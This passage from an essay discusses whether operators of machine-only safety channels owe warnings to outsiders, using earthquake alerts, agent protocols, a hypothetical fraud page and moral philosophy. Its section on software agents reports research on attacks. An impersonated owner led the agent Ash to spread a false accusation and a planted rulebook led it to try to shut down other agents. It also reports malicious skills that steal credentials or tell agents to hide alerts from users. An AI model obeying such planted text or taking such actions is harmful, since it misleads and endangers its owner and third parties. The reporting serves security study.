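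Neither case involved a machine-only channel, and the duty falls on states, not directly on companies. A government that knew a private network was detecting deadly hazards might have to make its operator share the warnings, but that would extend the judgments to a situation the Court did not consider. EU legislation is more specific about phone alerts. Since June 2022, it has required member states with public warning systems to ensure that mobile operators transmit warnings of major emergencies to the people affected.

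A warning can reach someone's phone and still be useless to them. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires governments to protect disabled people in situations of risk, including natural disasters, and to make emergency services accessible. This takes both alerts people can notice, such as a flashing light for those who can't hear a siren, and instructions they can follow. Someone who uses a wheelchair, for example, can't drop to the floor and crawl under a table.

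Language rules are less consistent. The preamble to the European traffic regulation encourages operators to present information in the same way whatever language people speak, and to rely on international road signs such as the skidding car, which people can understand without translation. In the United States, Wireless Emergency Alerts can carry Spanish text, but the Congressional Research Service notes that only some phones can display it. Someone with an old phone may therefore receive only the English warning.

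### One message in many formats

Sending separate warnings to phones, sirens, television stations and road signs takes time and can make them contradict each other. The Common Alerting Protocol avoids this by putting the warning in a single machine-readable file that many kinds of equipment can use.

The warning file has fixed fields for the sender, the hazard, and the hazard's urgency, severity and certainty. It also marks the affected area on a map and gives the warning's expiry time. The description and instructions can appear in several languages, and the file can also carry pictures or recorded speech. A phone could vibrate and show the Spanish text, while a television station shows the English text and a siren sounds. If the danger changes, the sender issues an update that refers to the original.

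This extends the idea of the lookup table that turns cause code 99 into a picture on a dashboard. The protocol lets an agency add another format without creating another warning, which removes most of the technical excuse for serving only one kind of recipient. But it doesn't translate anything itself, so somebody has to write the Spanish text or build software to produce it. It also can't help a person who has no device and is out of range of a siren.

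The United States uses the protocol in the national alerting system run by FEMA, the federal emergency agency. FEMA has to authenticate each alert before distributing it, which can add to the delay. A few extra seconds hardly matter for a flood warning, but they could use up most of the time an earthquake warning provides. ShakeAlert saves some time by preparing its text in advance: "Earthquake Detected! Drop, Cover, Hold On. Protect Yourself." Because the message is fixed, translators can work on it years before an earthquake. The direct connection to a train can operate without waiting for the public alert.

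AI agents with a fast private channel could use the same kind of file to send a slower warning to everyone else. The agency receiving those files would still have to decide which ones justified sounding a siren.

### False alarms and warning fatigue

The best reason to hold back some warnings is that people may stop responding if too many are wrong. Given cites "alert fatigue" as a reason for the limits ShakeAlert places on its partners. Part of the problem is that an earthquake's final strength isn't known when it starts. An agency that waits until it is sure of strong shaking will often warn people too late. Alerting at a lower threshold gives people more time, but more of them will brace for shaking that never becomes dangerous.

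In Japan, the panel examined 17 earthquakes from 2004 to 2006 that met the conditions for a public alert, and compared the forecast with the actual shaking in 161 areas. The forecast was exactly right in 44% of the areas and within one step on the scale in 89%. In 57 areas, or about 35%, the shaking was too weak to justify including them in the alert. People there might well have called the alert a false alarm even though the earthquake was real.

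Very large earthquakes can cause both missed warnings and false alarms. In March 2011, Japan's system issued a public warning about 8 seconds after the first wave from the Tohoku earthquake reached the nearest sensor. Twenty-seven bullet trains in the region stopped without derailing, according to *How to Prepare for a Strong Shaking*, but the proportion of false alarms doubled afterwards. The system also estimated the magnitude at 8.0 instead of 9.1. The Congressional Research Service cites a later analysis which found that better data would have extended the warning to a larger area.

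False alarms are more disruptive for some recipients than for others. Stopping a lift for a few minutes is a nuisance, and halting a semiconductor line can be expensive, but getting under a desk is almost no trouble. The Japanese panel noted that taking cover had fewer drawbacks than shutting down equipment. If only the harm from a single mistaken response mattered, people should often receive alerts at a lower threshold than machines do. The arguments for a higher threshold for people concern crowds, drivers and the effect of repeated alarms.

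Alarm fatigue would have to be quite strong to justify a much higher threshold. Suppose a low threshold gives timely warning of every damaging earthquake and a high threshold gives it for only half. The low threshold protects more people unless the extra alarms cut the share who respond by more than half.

Surveys suggest that people tolerate a fair amount of error. In preliminary results from a 2021 survey, about 70% of respondents who had received a ShakeAlert warning accepted that the system might have flaws and saw value in it. But attitudes don't reliably predict behaviour. The Congressional Research Service reports that people don't always take cover immediately when an alert arrives. Some pause, wait for confirmation or try to help others first. These reactions use up seconds of warning, but they aren't necessarily signs of fatigue, since people may react the same way to their first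 alert.

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so they offer more evidence on warning fatigue. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a higher share of recent warnings had been false. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and found no such pattern in whether people said they took shelter. The first study measures actual harm, but places with more false alarms may differ in other ways. The second relies on people's accounts of their own behaviour. Fatigue is therefore a reasonable concern but not an established fact, and these findings may not apply to warnings that give people only seconds, because tornado warnings give them minutes.

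Earthquake agencies have also kept public alerts rare, which makes fatigue hard to observe. Japan issued only 12 public warnings between October 2007 and December 2009, according to Shimoyama, Kiyomoto and colleagues. A person in any one region would have received far fewer.

An agency can reduce unnecessary alarms without keeping people uninformed. McGuire and colleagues found that ShakeAlert could raise its minimum magnitude to about 5.5 without weakening its performance in large earthquakes. Google's Android alerts instead vary with the expected shaking. Phones show a silent notification where the shaking is expected to be weak, and sound a loud alarm that overrides their settings only where it is likely to be at least moderate. People looking at their phones see either alert, but those asleep are woken only when stronger shaking is expected.

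## Software agents that warn one another

An earthquake agency decides who receives its alerts, but software agents can warn one another without an intermediary. Researchers recorded several cases of this in 2026. The cases are directly relevant to machine-only channels, but they are small, and none of the studies measured harm to people outside the channel.

### How agents exchange messages

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for an agent to use outside tools, such as a calendar or a payment service. *SkillGate* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious add-ons, explains that one agent can therefore connect to servers run by many companies. Agents can also load skills, which are text files of instructions for a particular kind of task. An agent that judges a skill relevant reads the file and treats it as authoritative, so a harmful skill can take effect as soon as the agent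 reads it.

Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. *Levels of Agentic Coordination* (Chopra, 2025) gives the example of two friends who want to sit together at a concert. If their agents can only use tools, each buys the best ticket it finds, and the friends end up in different sections. If both agents use A2A, they can agree on a section before they buy.

Chopra also describes an early-warning system called the Ripple Effect Protocol. Agents would pass on faint signals about what other people's agents were planning, so an agent could steer its user away from a Friday ticket rush before it was obvious. A fan without an agent would miss the signal but might find a shorter queue on Friday, which would be a spillover.

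A person could read many of these messages. A2A runs over HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, according to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025). But the messages pass between programs and need not appear on anyone's screen. The paper also describes a scheme in which two agents negotiate in ordinary language and then switch to a more compact data format.

They suggest, for example, that an agent that discovers a security flaw could use these links to warn other agents. Like the example of debris on the road in Dafoe and colleagues' paper, this one doesn't mention people.

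### A separate entrance for agents

Chan and colleagues go further and propose "agent channels", which would separate agents' traffic from other users' traffic on an existing service, such as a payment site. The channel could be a special software interface or a reserved block of internet addresses.

Malicious text can take over an agent and make it pass the text on to other agents, much as a computer worm spreads. One reason to give agents a separate channel is that a service could close it during such an outbreak and stay open to people. A plainer interface also gives attackers fewer places to hide instructions to an agent than a web page designed for people does. Separate traffic is easier to monitor, and the service could require agents to identify themselves or let their owners reverse unintended purchases.

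A service could attract agents to the agent channel by setting a looser limit on requests there than on the human channel. Few people click fast enough to notice the human channel's limit. But Chan and colleagues also mention shorter delays for agents, which would disadvantage someone trying to buy one of the last tickets by hand.

They discuss the risks that too few agents would use the channel and that other software would use it too, but not what people on the ordinary channel might lose. If agents no longer buy through the same page as everyone else, people may lose warnings about problems the agents might have noticed there. Suppose a criminal inserts code into an honest shop's checkout page to copy card numbers. Agents that pay through a separate interface are safe from the code, but they never see the page, so they can't report the problem.

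In 2025, Chan and colleagues wrote that agents had difficulty with websites built for people, and that services might need to introduce agent channels before this changed. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has since changed. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent, can use a browser where its owner is already logged in. Agents can therefore see the pages people see. Whether that helps anyone else depends on where the agents send their warnings.

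### Six agents and two owners

In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks testing six agents running on OpenClaw. Two of the agents discussed a suspicious request to move a file. Those two shared a chat server with their owner, while the other four were on a different owner's server.

The agent that had moved the file asked the owner whether it should be as cautious as the other agent. This exchange is a good model for warnings between agents because it ended with a question to the person whose files were at risk, who could use the warning. But it happened only once, and it began only after the owner had reminded both agents to check their email.

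Agents can spread false warnings in the same way. In a later test, a researcher impersonated the owner of an agent named Ash. The researcher made up an emergency in which a named man was trying to harm people, and told Ash to tell everyone. Ash emailed its entire contact list. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents, but couldn't because its account was suspended. Within minutes, people in the study were asking about the message.

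The false warning reached far more people than the genuine one, mainly because somebody had told Ash to spread it. Ash also gave another agent a link to a rulebook that an outsider had planted and could still edit. A rule in that rulebook had already led Ash to try to shut down other agents.

Other agents were harder to exploit. One decoded hidden text in a fake system update, recognised its purpose, and refused to post the update. The text instructed any agent reading it to send its identifier to an outside address. The agents exchanged no warnings, but the refusal protected every agent that would have read the post.

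### Warnings on Moltbook

On 30 January 2026, an agent posted a warning on Moltbook that another agent had scanned all 286 skills in an online directory and found one that stole passwords. The skill was disguised as a weather service. It read the file where OpenClaw kept its owner's credentials and sent the contents to an outside website. The agent that posted the warning called for signed skills, a record of who had checked each one, and a list of what each skill needed to access. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the post from a collection of 361,605 posts by 47,379 agents.

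VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026), published three days later, confirmed the danger, reporting that the security service had detected hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills within a few days. Either the agent's scan had missed many of them or attackers were adding them quickly.

The people at risk were the owners whose passwords the skill would steal. They could have read the post, since Dube and colleagues downloaded it through a public interface. But an owner would have had to know to look for it, and a week later agents were publishing more than 44,000 posts a day on the site.

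Once an agent has loaded a malicious skill that manipulates its behaviour, for example by telling it to suppress alerts to its user, the agent's owner needs to hear about the danger from another source. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of 157 confirmed malicious skills, found 632 security problems in them, 119 of which involved such manipulation.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. They found that 18.4% of the posts contained language that might prompt another agent to act. These posts drew a higher share of cautionary replies than other posts, although most replies overall were neutral.

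Manik and Wang's study is weak evidence that agents protect one another. They counted keywords, so "we should all be kinder" would qualify as an instruction, and a reply containing the word "risky" would count as a caution even if it was agreeing with a warning in the original post. Their archive probably missed most of the replies, because it held one comment for every seven posts, while Dube and colleagues collected about eight comments per post. Manik and Wang acknowledge that they can't tell whether any agent followed an instruction or heeded a caution.

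Dube and colleagues doubt that agents on Moltbook learn from each other in any lasting way. They inspected OpenClaw's software and concluded that an agent's posts depend mostly on the text it is given at the time, including its identity file, its stored notes and the thread it is answering. A warning may therefore change what an agent writes next but have no effect the following day, unless the agent saves it. They also classed almost half of the comments as having little substance and found that 1% of agents produced 76% of the activity.

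Other observers disagree about how significant the site is. Zenity Labs, a security research group, saw agents explain how a manipulative post was trying to attract votes, and called this an early form of threat detection by agents. *Got a Secret?* (2026) describes such resistance to manipulation as inconsistent. A University College London researcher told Fortune (2026) that the conversations between agents were mostly performance and that some were faked.

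A more organised alternative is PromptIntel's *MoltThreats*, a security feed for agents. An agent can report an attack, download a list of threats that PromptIntel has validated, and apply the recommended protections automatically. The agent keeps the current rules in a file on its owner's computer. The directory page lists about 2,600 downloads, which doesn't show how many agents still use the feed. ClawHub's *MoltThreats* (2026), a page of security audit results, notes that the instructions require the user's consent, so owners have some part in the process. People without an agent have no part in it, even when the same threat could reach them.

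### Do models prefer what other models write?

If agents trust other agents' writing more than people's, they might ignore a human's warning. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, ran the experiments closest to testing this. Five language models wrote descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each of which already had a description written by a person. The same models then chose between the human and machine versions, seeing each pair in both orders.

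A model might choose the machine's version simply because it is better written. To check this, Laurito and colleagues asked 13 research assistants to make the same choices without knowing which version was the machine's. The table shows how often each group preferred the machine's version.

| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
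| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Film summaries | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products, moderate for abstracts and absent for GPT-3.5's film summaries. Only six people judged each type of item, so the human figures are rough. Newer models have also long since replaced the ones tested.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data to see whether each model favoured its own writing. Across 21,828 valid choices, models picked their own text about 2 percentage points more often than the general pattern predicted, a difference indistinguishable from chance. The study would very probably have detected a difference of 5 points. The preference is therefore for machine-written text in general. If it extends to warnings, agents should be about as receptive to warnings from another company's agents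 as to those from their own company's.

Żatuchin also found that the order of the two texts often mattered more than their content. In a typical run, order alone decided about 40% of the comparisons. Because each pair appeared in both orders, this effect pulls the results towards 50% and probably hides some of the preference.

None of this shows that agents ignore people's warnings. The models had to choose between two sales pitches for the same item, while an agent that receives a single warning from a person has no competing text to choose instead. The pitches also didn't name a sender, and a sender's apparent authority can matter a great deal. Ash, for example, spread a false accusation because it believed the request came from its owner.

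The results are more worrying when two texts conflict. Suppose a customer's angry, misspelled review calls a shop a fraud, and the shop's polished, machine-written page says otherwise. An agent with the bias that Laurito and colleagues measured might favour the shop. The customer could have a model rewrite the review, but people would then have to pay for a model to get a fair hearing, a cost that Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax". Researchers could test for this bias directly by giving agents the same warning in both styles and recording whether they stopped what they were doing.

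### A fraudulent payment page

In a hypothetical example, a fake shop takes card details from 100 buyers an hour, of whom 40 are software agents buying for their owners and 60 are people. Every victim complains immediately, and the bank that handles the payments closes the page after 500 complaints. Without warnings, the page closes after five hours.

Now suppose that after the first hour, an agent notices that someone registered the shop's web address only the day before. It warns other agents, and they all stay away. Complaints then arrive at 60 an hour instead of 100, so the bank takes longer to reach 500.

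| | Agents' owners defrauded | Other people defrauded | Time until the page closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 200 | 300 | 5 hours |
| Agents warn only each other | 40 | 460 | 7 hours 40 minutes |
| Agents also warn the bank, which checks for half an hour | 40 | 90 | 1 hour 30 minutes |

When the agents warn only each other, the total stays at 500, but 160 of the losses move from agents' owners to other people. Someone who shops in the sixth hour loses money on a page that would already have closed if the agents had kept falling for it. This is shifted harm, although no agent did anything to the people who suffered it. The bank had relied partly on complaints from the agents' owners to detect the fraud, and the owners stopped complaining because they were no longer being defrauded.

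The result depends on the bank waiting for a fixed number of complaints. If the bank would have closed the page after five hours regardless of complaints, 300 people would lose money with or without the agents' warning. That would be exclusion without shifted harm, provided someone could easily have passed the warning on.

Judging by the five barriers, this would probably take few resources. Most shoppers already have the necessary equipment, a browser that can block a web address, but their browsers don't receive the agents' reports. Permission is the main obstacle if the feed admits only agents or paying customers. If the operator closed the feed only to sell subscriptions, that restriction would fail the test of purpose in the ship radio treaties. The format is easy to translate because the essential content is one web address and the word "fraud".

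Speed is much less of a problem than it was with braking cars, because a browser can check a list faster than most people can type in a card number. The slow part is deciding whether the report is true. Attention matters more, because people who see too many warnings start to ignore them. Blocking the page would therefore protect more people than showing a message beside it.

The strongest reason not to pass on every report immediately is that some will be false. A rival could send an agent to accuse an honest shop. An agent that avoids the shop on suspicion can usually buy elsewhere, but a shop that every browser blocks may lose a day's income. It would make sense for agents to act on a single report and for browsers to wait for a check, as Japan's public earthquake alerts wait for a second sensor. The half-hour in the table allows time for this check.

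Once agents stop paying, the fraudster could also adapt by showing them an honest-looking shop and showing the fake one only to people, who would then get no warning from agents. Agents are also not always safer shoppers than people. *ClawdPwned*, an analysis of OpenClaw skills, identified 49 that were probably malicious, including a shopping skill that collected full credit card details.

### Proposals for governing groups of agents

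In the third case in the table, someone has to receive the agents' report and act on it for everyone. Chan and colleagues propose incident-reporting systems that would accept reports from agents as well as people. They observe that existing AI reporting programmes collect information only from humans, and that neither governments nor companies have committed to respond to the broader programmes run by civil society groups. To discourage floods of false reports, they suggest linking an agent to a legally identifiable person or company, without necessarily making that identity public.

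A September 2026 memo from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder, and the Brookings Institution, a think tank, covers similar ground. It grew out of a workshop of 40 experts, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet*. The foundation's announcement, *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, lists five areas for action:

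- identify agents, with standard IDs and registries
- evaluate how they behave with other systems
- monitor them continuously, with automatic containment
- report incidents before they spread
- use liability, insurance and purchasing rules to reward good behaviour.

Several of these would help with the fake shop. An ID would help the bank assess who was accusing the shop, and liability could give the feed's operator a reason to forward the accusation. But the announcement doesn't list warning the public as an area for action. A reporting system could fit the announcement's description and still send every report to developers and regulators without warning the shoppers who visit the page.

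Pattison and colleagues start from the user's perspective and argue that websites block agents too freely, often in secret. They propose three principles. First, anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an authorised agent. Second, websites should disclose how they treat agents, and agents should disclose what they are doing and for whom. Third, a website should restrict agents only to address a concrete harm, and by the least restrictive means.

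The first principle would let more people benefit from agents' warnings and keep agents on ordinary pages where they can spot problems. Pattison and colleagues also expect agents to help users identify shared grievances and coordinate complaints, so the bank's 500 complaints could arrive sooner. People without agents would benefit only indirectly. Under the second principle, however, a fraudulent page could use an agent's declaration to decide which version to show the agent. Agents that check pages for fraud may therefore need permission to visit without declaring themselves.

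Timing is a further difficulty. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a "temporal asymmetry" between AI systems and the people around them. With AI, changes that might take an organisation months can take days, while people need weeks to years to develop new skills, laws and customs. The paper makes an argument about how societies adapt and does not measure warnings, but the same mismatch appeared within hours in the fake shop case, where the agents changed course after one report while the bank waited for hundreds.

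One response is to automate the public side as well, so that a confirmed report blocks the page in every browser within minutes. This calls for care because, according to Trivedi and colleagues, people stop cooperating with arrangements they no longer accept as legitimate, especially when they have no say in decisions that affect them. A shopkeeper whose site is blocked automatically would need a quick way to appeal to a person.

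## Is there a duty to share the protection?

Measurements can establish who goes without a warning, but not whether anyone owes it to them. The argument that somebody does has four premises:

1. The channel carries information about dangers that humans also face.
2. That information could protect them in time.
3. Without it, they bear a risk that was avoidable or that the channel has added.
4. Whoever runs a safety channel in a shared space owes its benefit to the people exposed there, if the cost is reasonable.

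If all four hold, the operator must share the protection. The first three are factual, and whether they hold depends on the channel. The fourth is a moral claim and needs the most defence.

In a hypothetical case, a connected car is travelling at 36 km/h when another car warns it of ice on a bend 200 metres ahead. A cyclist with no receiver is riding 30 metres behind the first car at 6 metres per second. The ice is transparent, so the cyclist can't see it.

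### A shared danger and enough time

Ice threatens both the car and the cyclist, but the cyclist more, since a car that slides usually stays upright. Much of what passes over machine-only channels, such as a car's request for a slot at a junction, contains no news of a hazard, so the operator has no warning to share. When a message does warn of a hazard, the duty to share it depends on who is in danger, not on who the message was written for. The agents on Moltbook that discussed a malicious skill were writing for other agents, but the passwords it stole belonged to people.

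The cyclist has time to act on a warning, though operators may object that people are too slow to use one from a machine. That objection holds in the last tenth of a second before a collision, but the cyclist will take about 38 seconds to reach the ice. With a reaction time of a second and a half and braking at 3 metres per second squared, the cyclist needs 15 metres to stop, so a warning at any point in the next 35 seconds would be early enough.

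Even when people have too little time to respond, a machine can often act for them, as when trains brake automatically after an earthquake alert. The objection holds only when neither a person nor a machine could do anything useful.

### Added risk and withheld protection

The channel sometimes leaves the cyclist worse off, so an operator who accepts all this can't always defend it as harmless. Suppose the cyclist is only 5 metres behind the car and both are moving at 6 metres per second. If the car responds to the ice report by braking at 7 metres per second squared, it stops in under 3 metres. The cyclist then has less than 8 metres in which to stop and needs 15, so the braking that makes the car safer puts the cyclist in danger.

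*Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) offers a principle for such cases from tort law, which decides when one person must compensate another for an injury. Fletcher argues that victims have a right to compensation when the risk that injured them was greater than, and of a different order from, the risk they imposed in return. Two aircraft flying near each other impose roughly equal risks, so neither owner owes the other anything for a collision unless someone was negligent. But an aircraft endangers people in the houses below, who don't endanger it, so its owner should pay for damage on the ground even if the pilot flew carefully.

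Two ordinary drivers, like the two aircraft, impose similar risks on each other. A channel that shifts harm changes this, because the connected car then imposes more risk on the other driver than it receives. Fletcher contrasts this principle with one that weighs total benefits against total costs. In one case from the model of chance meetings, average risk fell by 5% while humans' risk rose by 3%. Weighing totals would excuse the operator, but under Fletcher's principle the people whose risk rose would have a claim. The principle is incomplete, since it also seems to matter who could have avoided the danger more easily. In the braking example, though, that is probably the car, which had 200 metres to slow down.

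If the channel doesn't help the cyclist but adds no risk, the cyclist still has a complaint, though a weaker one. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions, then asks what could override it. Letting a greater benefit to anyone override the right would allow one person to be sacrificed for the convenience of others, while counting only benefits to the exposed person would let anyone veto a stranger's driving.

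Hansson's next rule allows people to exchange risks, so I may drive near you because you may drive near me. Someone who never drives gains little from this, so Hansson widens the exchange. A person might live beside a factory whose products they never use, but buy goods from another factory that endangers somebody else. This wider rule still permits a society in which one class leads a protected life while another does the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore adds that a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

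A carmaker's vehicles already endanger the cyclist, so under Hansson's rule it matters how the gains from making traffic safer are divided. A cyclist may benefit from motor traffic overall, through deliveries for example, and still receive too small a share of a new protection. Anyone whose machines impose the risk therefore has to show more than that the cyclist is no worse off than before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) adds that a fair system may have to remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disability. A warning that only sighted people could use might therefore be unfair.

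An expert group advising the European Commission took a similar view of driverless vehicles in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). Its recommendations, as listed by Aalto University (2021), include redressing "inequalities in vulnerability among road users". That goes further than avoiding new harm, because it covers dangers that cyclists already faced.

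Hansson's rule doesn't apply to every operator, however. A company that sells road-weather data and runs no vehicles puts nobody at risk. If it owes the cyclist a warning, it must be because of a general duty to help.

### The child in the pond

The best-known argument for such a duty is Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning and can save the child by wading in and getting their clothes muddy. Singer thinks the passer-by must do so, and concludes more generally that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. A weaker version requires us to prevent only very bad things, and only when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant.

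The weaker version is enough to establish a duty to share many safety channels. If the weather company can post its ice reports on a public website for a few euros a day, it gives up nothing of moral significance. Under the stronger version, it might have to give up most of its profits, since Singer accepts that his principle could require people to work full time to relieve suffering. Many people reject the argument because it demands so much. The premise about operators avoids this objection by limiting the duty to a reasonable cost.

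Singer also denies that distance or the presence of other helpers reduces the duty. He wrote that fast communication had removed the practical excuse for favouring people nearby, and a data company can now warn a cyclist in another country as easily as one outside its office. On his view, an operator couldn't excuse itself on the grounds that ten others had received the same ice report. But Singer allows that people who act later may have less to do, because they can see what others have already given. If a car could tell that the cyclist had already been warned, it wouldn't need to repeat the warning, which would also help limit warning fatigue.

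The passer-by at the pond can see the child, while a warning usually protects someone nobody can identify. Hansson observes that societies pay far more to rescue identified people, such as trapped miners, than to prevent the same number of deaths among people they can't identify. He finds this difference hard to justify, since the suffering seems to be the same, although he considers the reply that we have stronger duties to people with whom we have some relationship. In any case, if the car's rear camera has detected the bicycle 30 metres behind, the car's software has both the location of the ice and the position of a particular person riding towards it.

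Easy rescue explains less well why the duty falls on the operator, because a pedestrian who spots the ice should shout too. The operator differs from other potential rescuers because it has the information first, can deliver it most easily and often runs the vehicles that add to the danger. Some of the duty may belong to a road authority instead, especially if reaching people requires signs that companies aren't allowed to put up.

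### Holding protection back

A duty to share could do serious harm if it barred agents from using a warning until every human could use it. If Japan had applied such a rule to earthquake alerts, the railways around Tokyo would have had no notice of the July 2007 earthquake, with no benefit to the public.

Philosophers call this levelling down. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, considers the view that inequality is bad in itself. On this view, blinding everyone who can see would be in one way an improvement, even though it would help no blind person. Those who hold the view can add that the policy would be much worse overall. But Parfit objects that nothing about it would be good, and Parfit (2012) argues that a verdict about what is worse overall doesn't answer this, because a moral theory can also be wrong about which facts make an outcome better. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling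 Down Objection* argues that egalitarians can resist the objection.

The duty to share doesn't depend on who wins that dispute. Parfit describes another kind of egalitarian, who thinks that people who neither chose to be worse off nor are to blame for it can demand help to catch up with everyone else, but can't demand that anyone else be brought down.

Parfit also describes the Priority View, on which benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. He compares the worse off to people high on a mountain, who would find it hard to breathe even if no one were lower down. On this view, the cyclist has a claim to a warning because they are badly exposed, and the greater safety of connected cars is relevant mainly as evidence that protection is possible. A cyclist might therefore have priority over the driver of an old car, though Parfit's view concerns how people's lives go as a whole,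 of which their risk on one road is only a small part.

Switching off a channel is levelling down only if it doesn't help outsiders. In the earlier road example, every driver began with a risk of 10 in a million per trip, and the channel cut it to 6 for its members. If outsiders' risk is still 10, closing the channel helps nobody. But if the channel has shifted harm onto outsiders and raised their risk to 12, closing it lowers their risk by 2 and raises members' risk by 4. Total risk would then fall if fewer than a third of drivers were members. If we gave outsiders' risk double weight because they were worse off, closing the channel would be better whenever fewer than half of drivers were members. Fixing the cause of the shifted harm, such as sharp braking, would normally be better than closing the channel.

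A related puzzle concerns operators who had no duty to build a channel. *All or nothing but if not all next best or nothing* discusses a case in which you can save one or both of two children from a deadly threat, but would lose your arms either way. It seems permissible to do nothing but wrong to save only one. By the same reasoning, a company that was free not to build a warning system would still act wrongly if it built one that left out cyclists it could have included at no extra cost. In practice, including them will usually add some cost, which weakens the parallel but doesn't remove it if the cost is small.

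The philosopher Joe Horton noticed an awkward implication, which is that if you aren't going to save both children, it seems you ought to save neither. An operator unwilling to share would then have to shut the channel down, which is levelling down again. The paper's solution is that saving only one child is wrong when you could save both, but permissible given that you aren't going to save both. Likewise, an operator that refuses to share is doing wrong, but it shouldn't leave its own passengers unprotected too.

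Regulators could let agents use a channel at once and set a deadline for sharing it with outsiders. Suppose a channel would prevent ten serious injuries a month among its members, and the work needed to include outsiders takes six months. Making everyone wait would allow 60 injuries and protect no outsider any sooner. The operator may miss the deadline, however, particularly since its own reasons to include humans weaken as they become a smaller share of traffic. A penalty that grew with each month of delay would help replace that incentive.

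### Benefiting without paying

Marconi complained that rivals would profit from stations they hadn't paid for, and operators of modern channels could make the same complaint about cyclists. If outsiders receive the warnings free, some drivers may stop paying for the equipment that produces them, and everybody could get fewer warnings.

That is a good reason to fund the channel, but a poor reason to keep people off it. A price makes most sense when one person's use leaves less for others. *Legal and Ethical Implications of Applications based on Agreement Technologies* (Santos, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) describes junctions that auction the right to cross. In simulations, drivers who bid more waited less. The auction raised the average delay at a single junction compared with first come, first served, but lowered average travel time across a network of junctions with adjustable minimum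 prices. Crossing slots have to be rationed because each can go to only one car, whereas a hazard warning can be shared without leaving less for anyone else.

Cyclists aren't simply getting something for nothing, either, because they already bear part of the danger that motor traffic creates. *Distributive and Corrective Justice* (2000) argues that accident law should pay more attention to sharing the burdens and benefits of risky activities fairly. On that approach, a cyclist's free warning could count as partial repayment for a risk that drivers impose.

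Someone must still pay for sharing the protection. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether the information in smart vehicles' video feeds could be distributed in a way that sets fair prices, protects privacy and gives people good incentives to take part, but they leave the question open. An operator could give away hazard warnings and charge for everything else, such as route planning. Public money or a levy on connected vehicles could cover the remaining cost.

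A carmaker might offer to pay only its own share, arguing that if ten companies would each need to contribute €1 million, it shouldn't have to pay more because the others refuse. Singer discusses the same argument about donations of £5 to a relief fund. He says it would be sound if everyone did contribute, but they don't, so more money is still needed and would still prevent suffering. A company that paid for everyone could lose sales to competitors that pay nothing, and at some point the cost stops being reasonable. A law requiring all ten to pay their share avoids this problem.

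### Forgery, tracking and refusal

People can be allowed to receive messages on a channel without being allowed to send them, so opening it doesn't have to let strangers fill it with false alarms. Most of the threat comes from senders, and it exists on a closed channel too. For example, in what Chan and colleagues call a Sybil attack, one person creates many fake identities to undermine a network. Somebody could pose as 50 cars and report ice on a residential street to keep traffic away.

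Digital signatures help if each one belongs to a real vehicle, so that 50 reports require 50 cars. The operator could also wait for a second car or a roadside thermometer to confirm the ice before warning the public, since a patch of ice may last for hours.

Privacy also depends on what the operator shares. A cyclist needs to know where the ice is, but not which car found it. Removing the car's identity usually hides the driver, but on an empty lane at five in the morning a neighbour could still guess whose car had just passed. Publishing the report a few minutes late, or giving only the hour, would make guessing harder. The more serious worry is that outsiders may have to broadcast their own movements to get protection. A device that only receives warnings avoids this. The European expert group's recommendations include safeguarding informed consent and protecting the privacy of groups as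 well as individuals.

Some people will refuse even that. An operator that has fairly offered someone a receiver has probably met its duty to provide one. But a cyclist who turns one down hasn't accepted the risk of being hit, and the operator must still make its vehicles drive carefully nearby.

Fletcher's theory supports this. Under it, victims lose their claim to compensation if they also contributed an excessive risk, because that makes the two sides' risks equal again. A cyclist who rides without a receiver doesn't endanger the people in the car, so the cyclist keeps the claim. This is also a reason to be wary of making right of way depend on transmitting, as the proposed American drone rule would.

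### Five designs on the icy road

An operator or regulator that accepts the duty still has to choose how to carry it out. The table compares how five designs address the barriers that keep people from a channel's protection. The comparison is based on reasoning, not trials, and the prices and rates that follow are invented.

| Design | Equipment | Permission | Format | Speed | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
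| Human-readable copy of each alert | Solved if lights or signs carry it | Solved | Solved | Only if there are seconds to spare | Can make it worse |
| Agents act cautiously near unconnected people | Solved | Solved | Solved | Solved | Solved |
| Free or subsidised receivers | Solved for people who carry one | Solved if the channel is open | Solved if the device translates | Only if there are seconds to spare | Can make it worse |
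| Slowdown for everyone | Mostly solved | Solved | Solved | Gives people more time | Helps a little |
| Separate reporting of outcomes | No direct effect | No direct effect | No direct effect | No direct effect | No direct effect |

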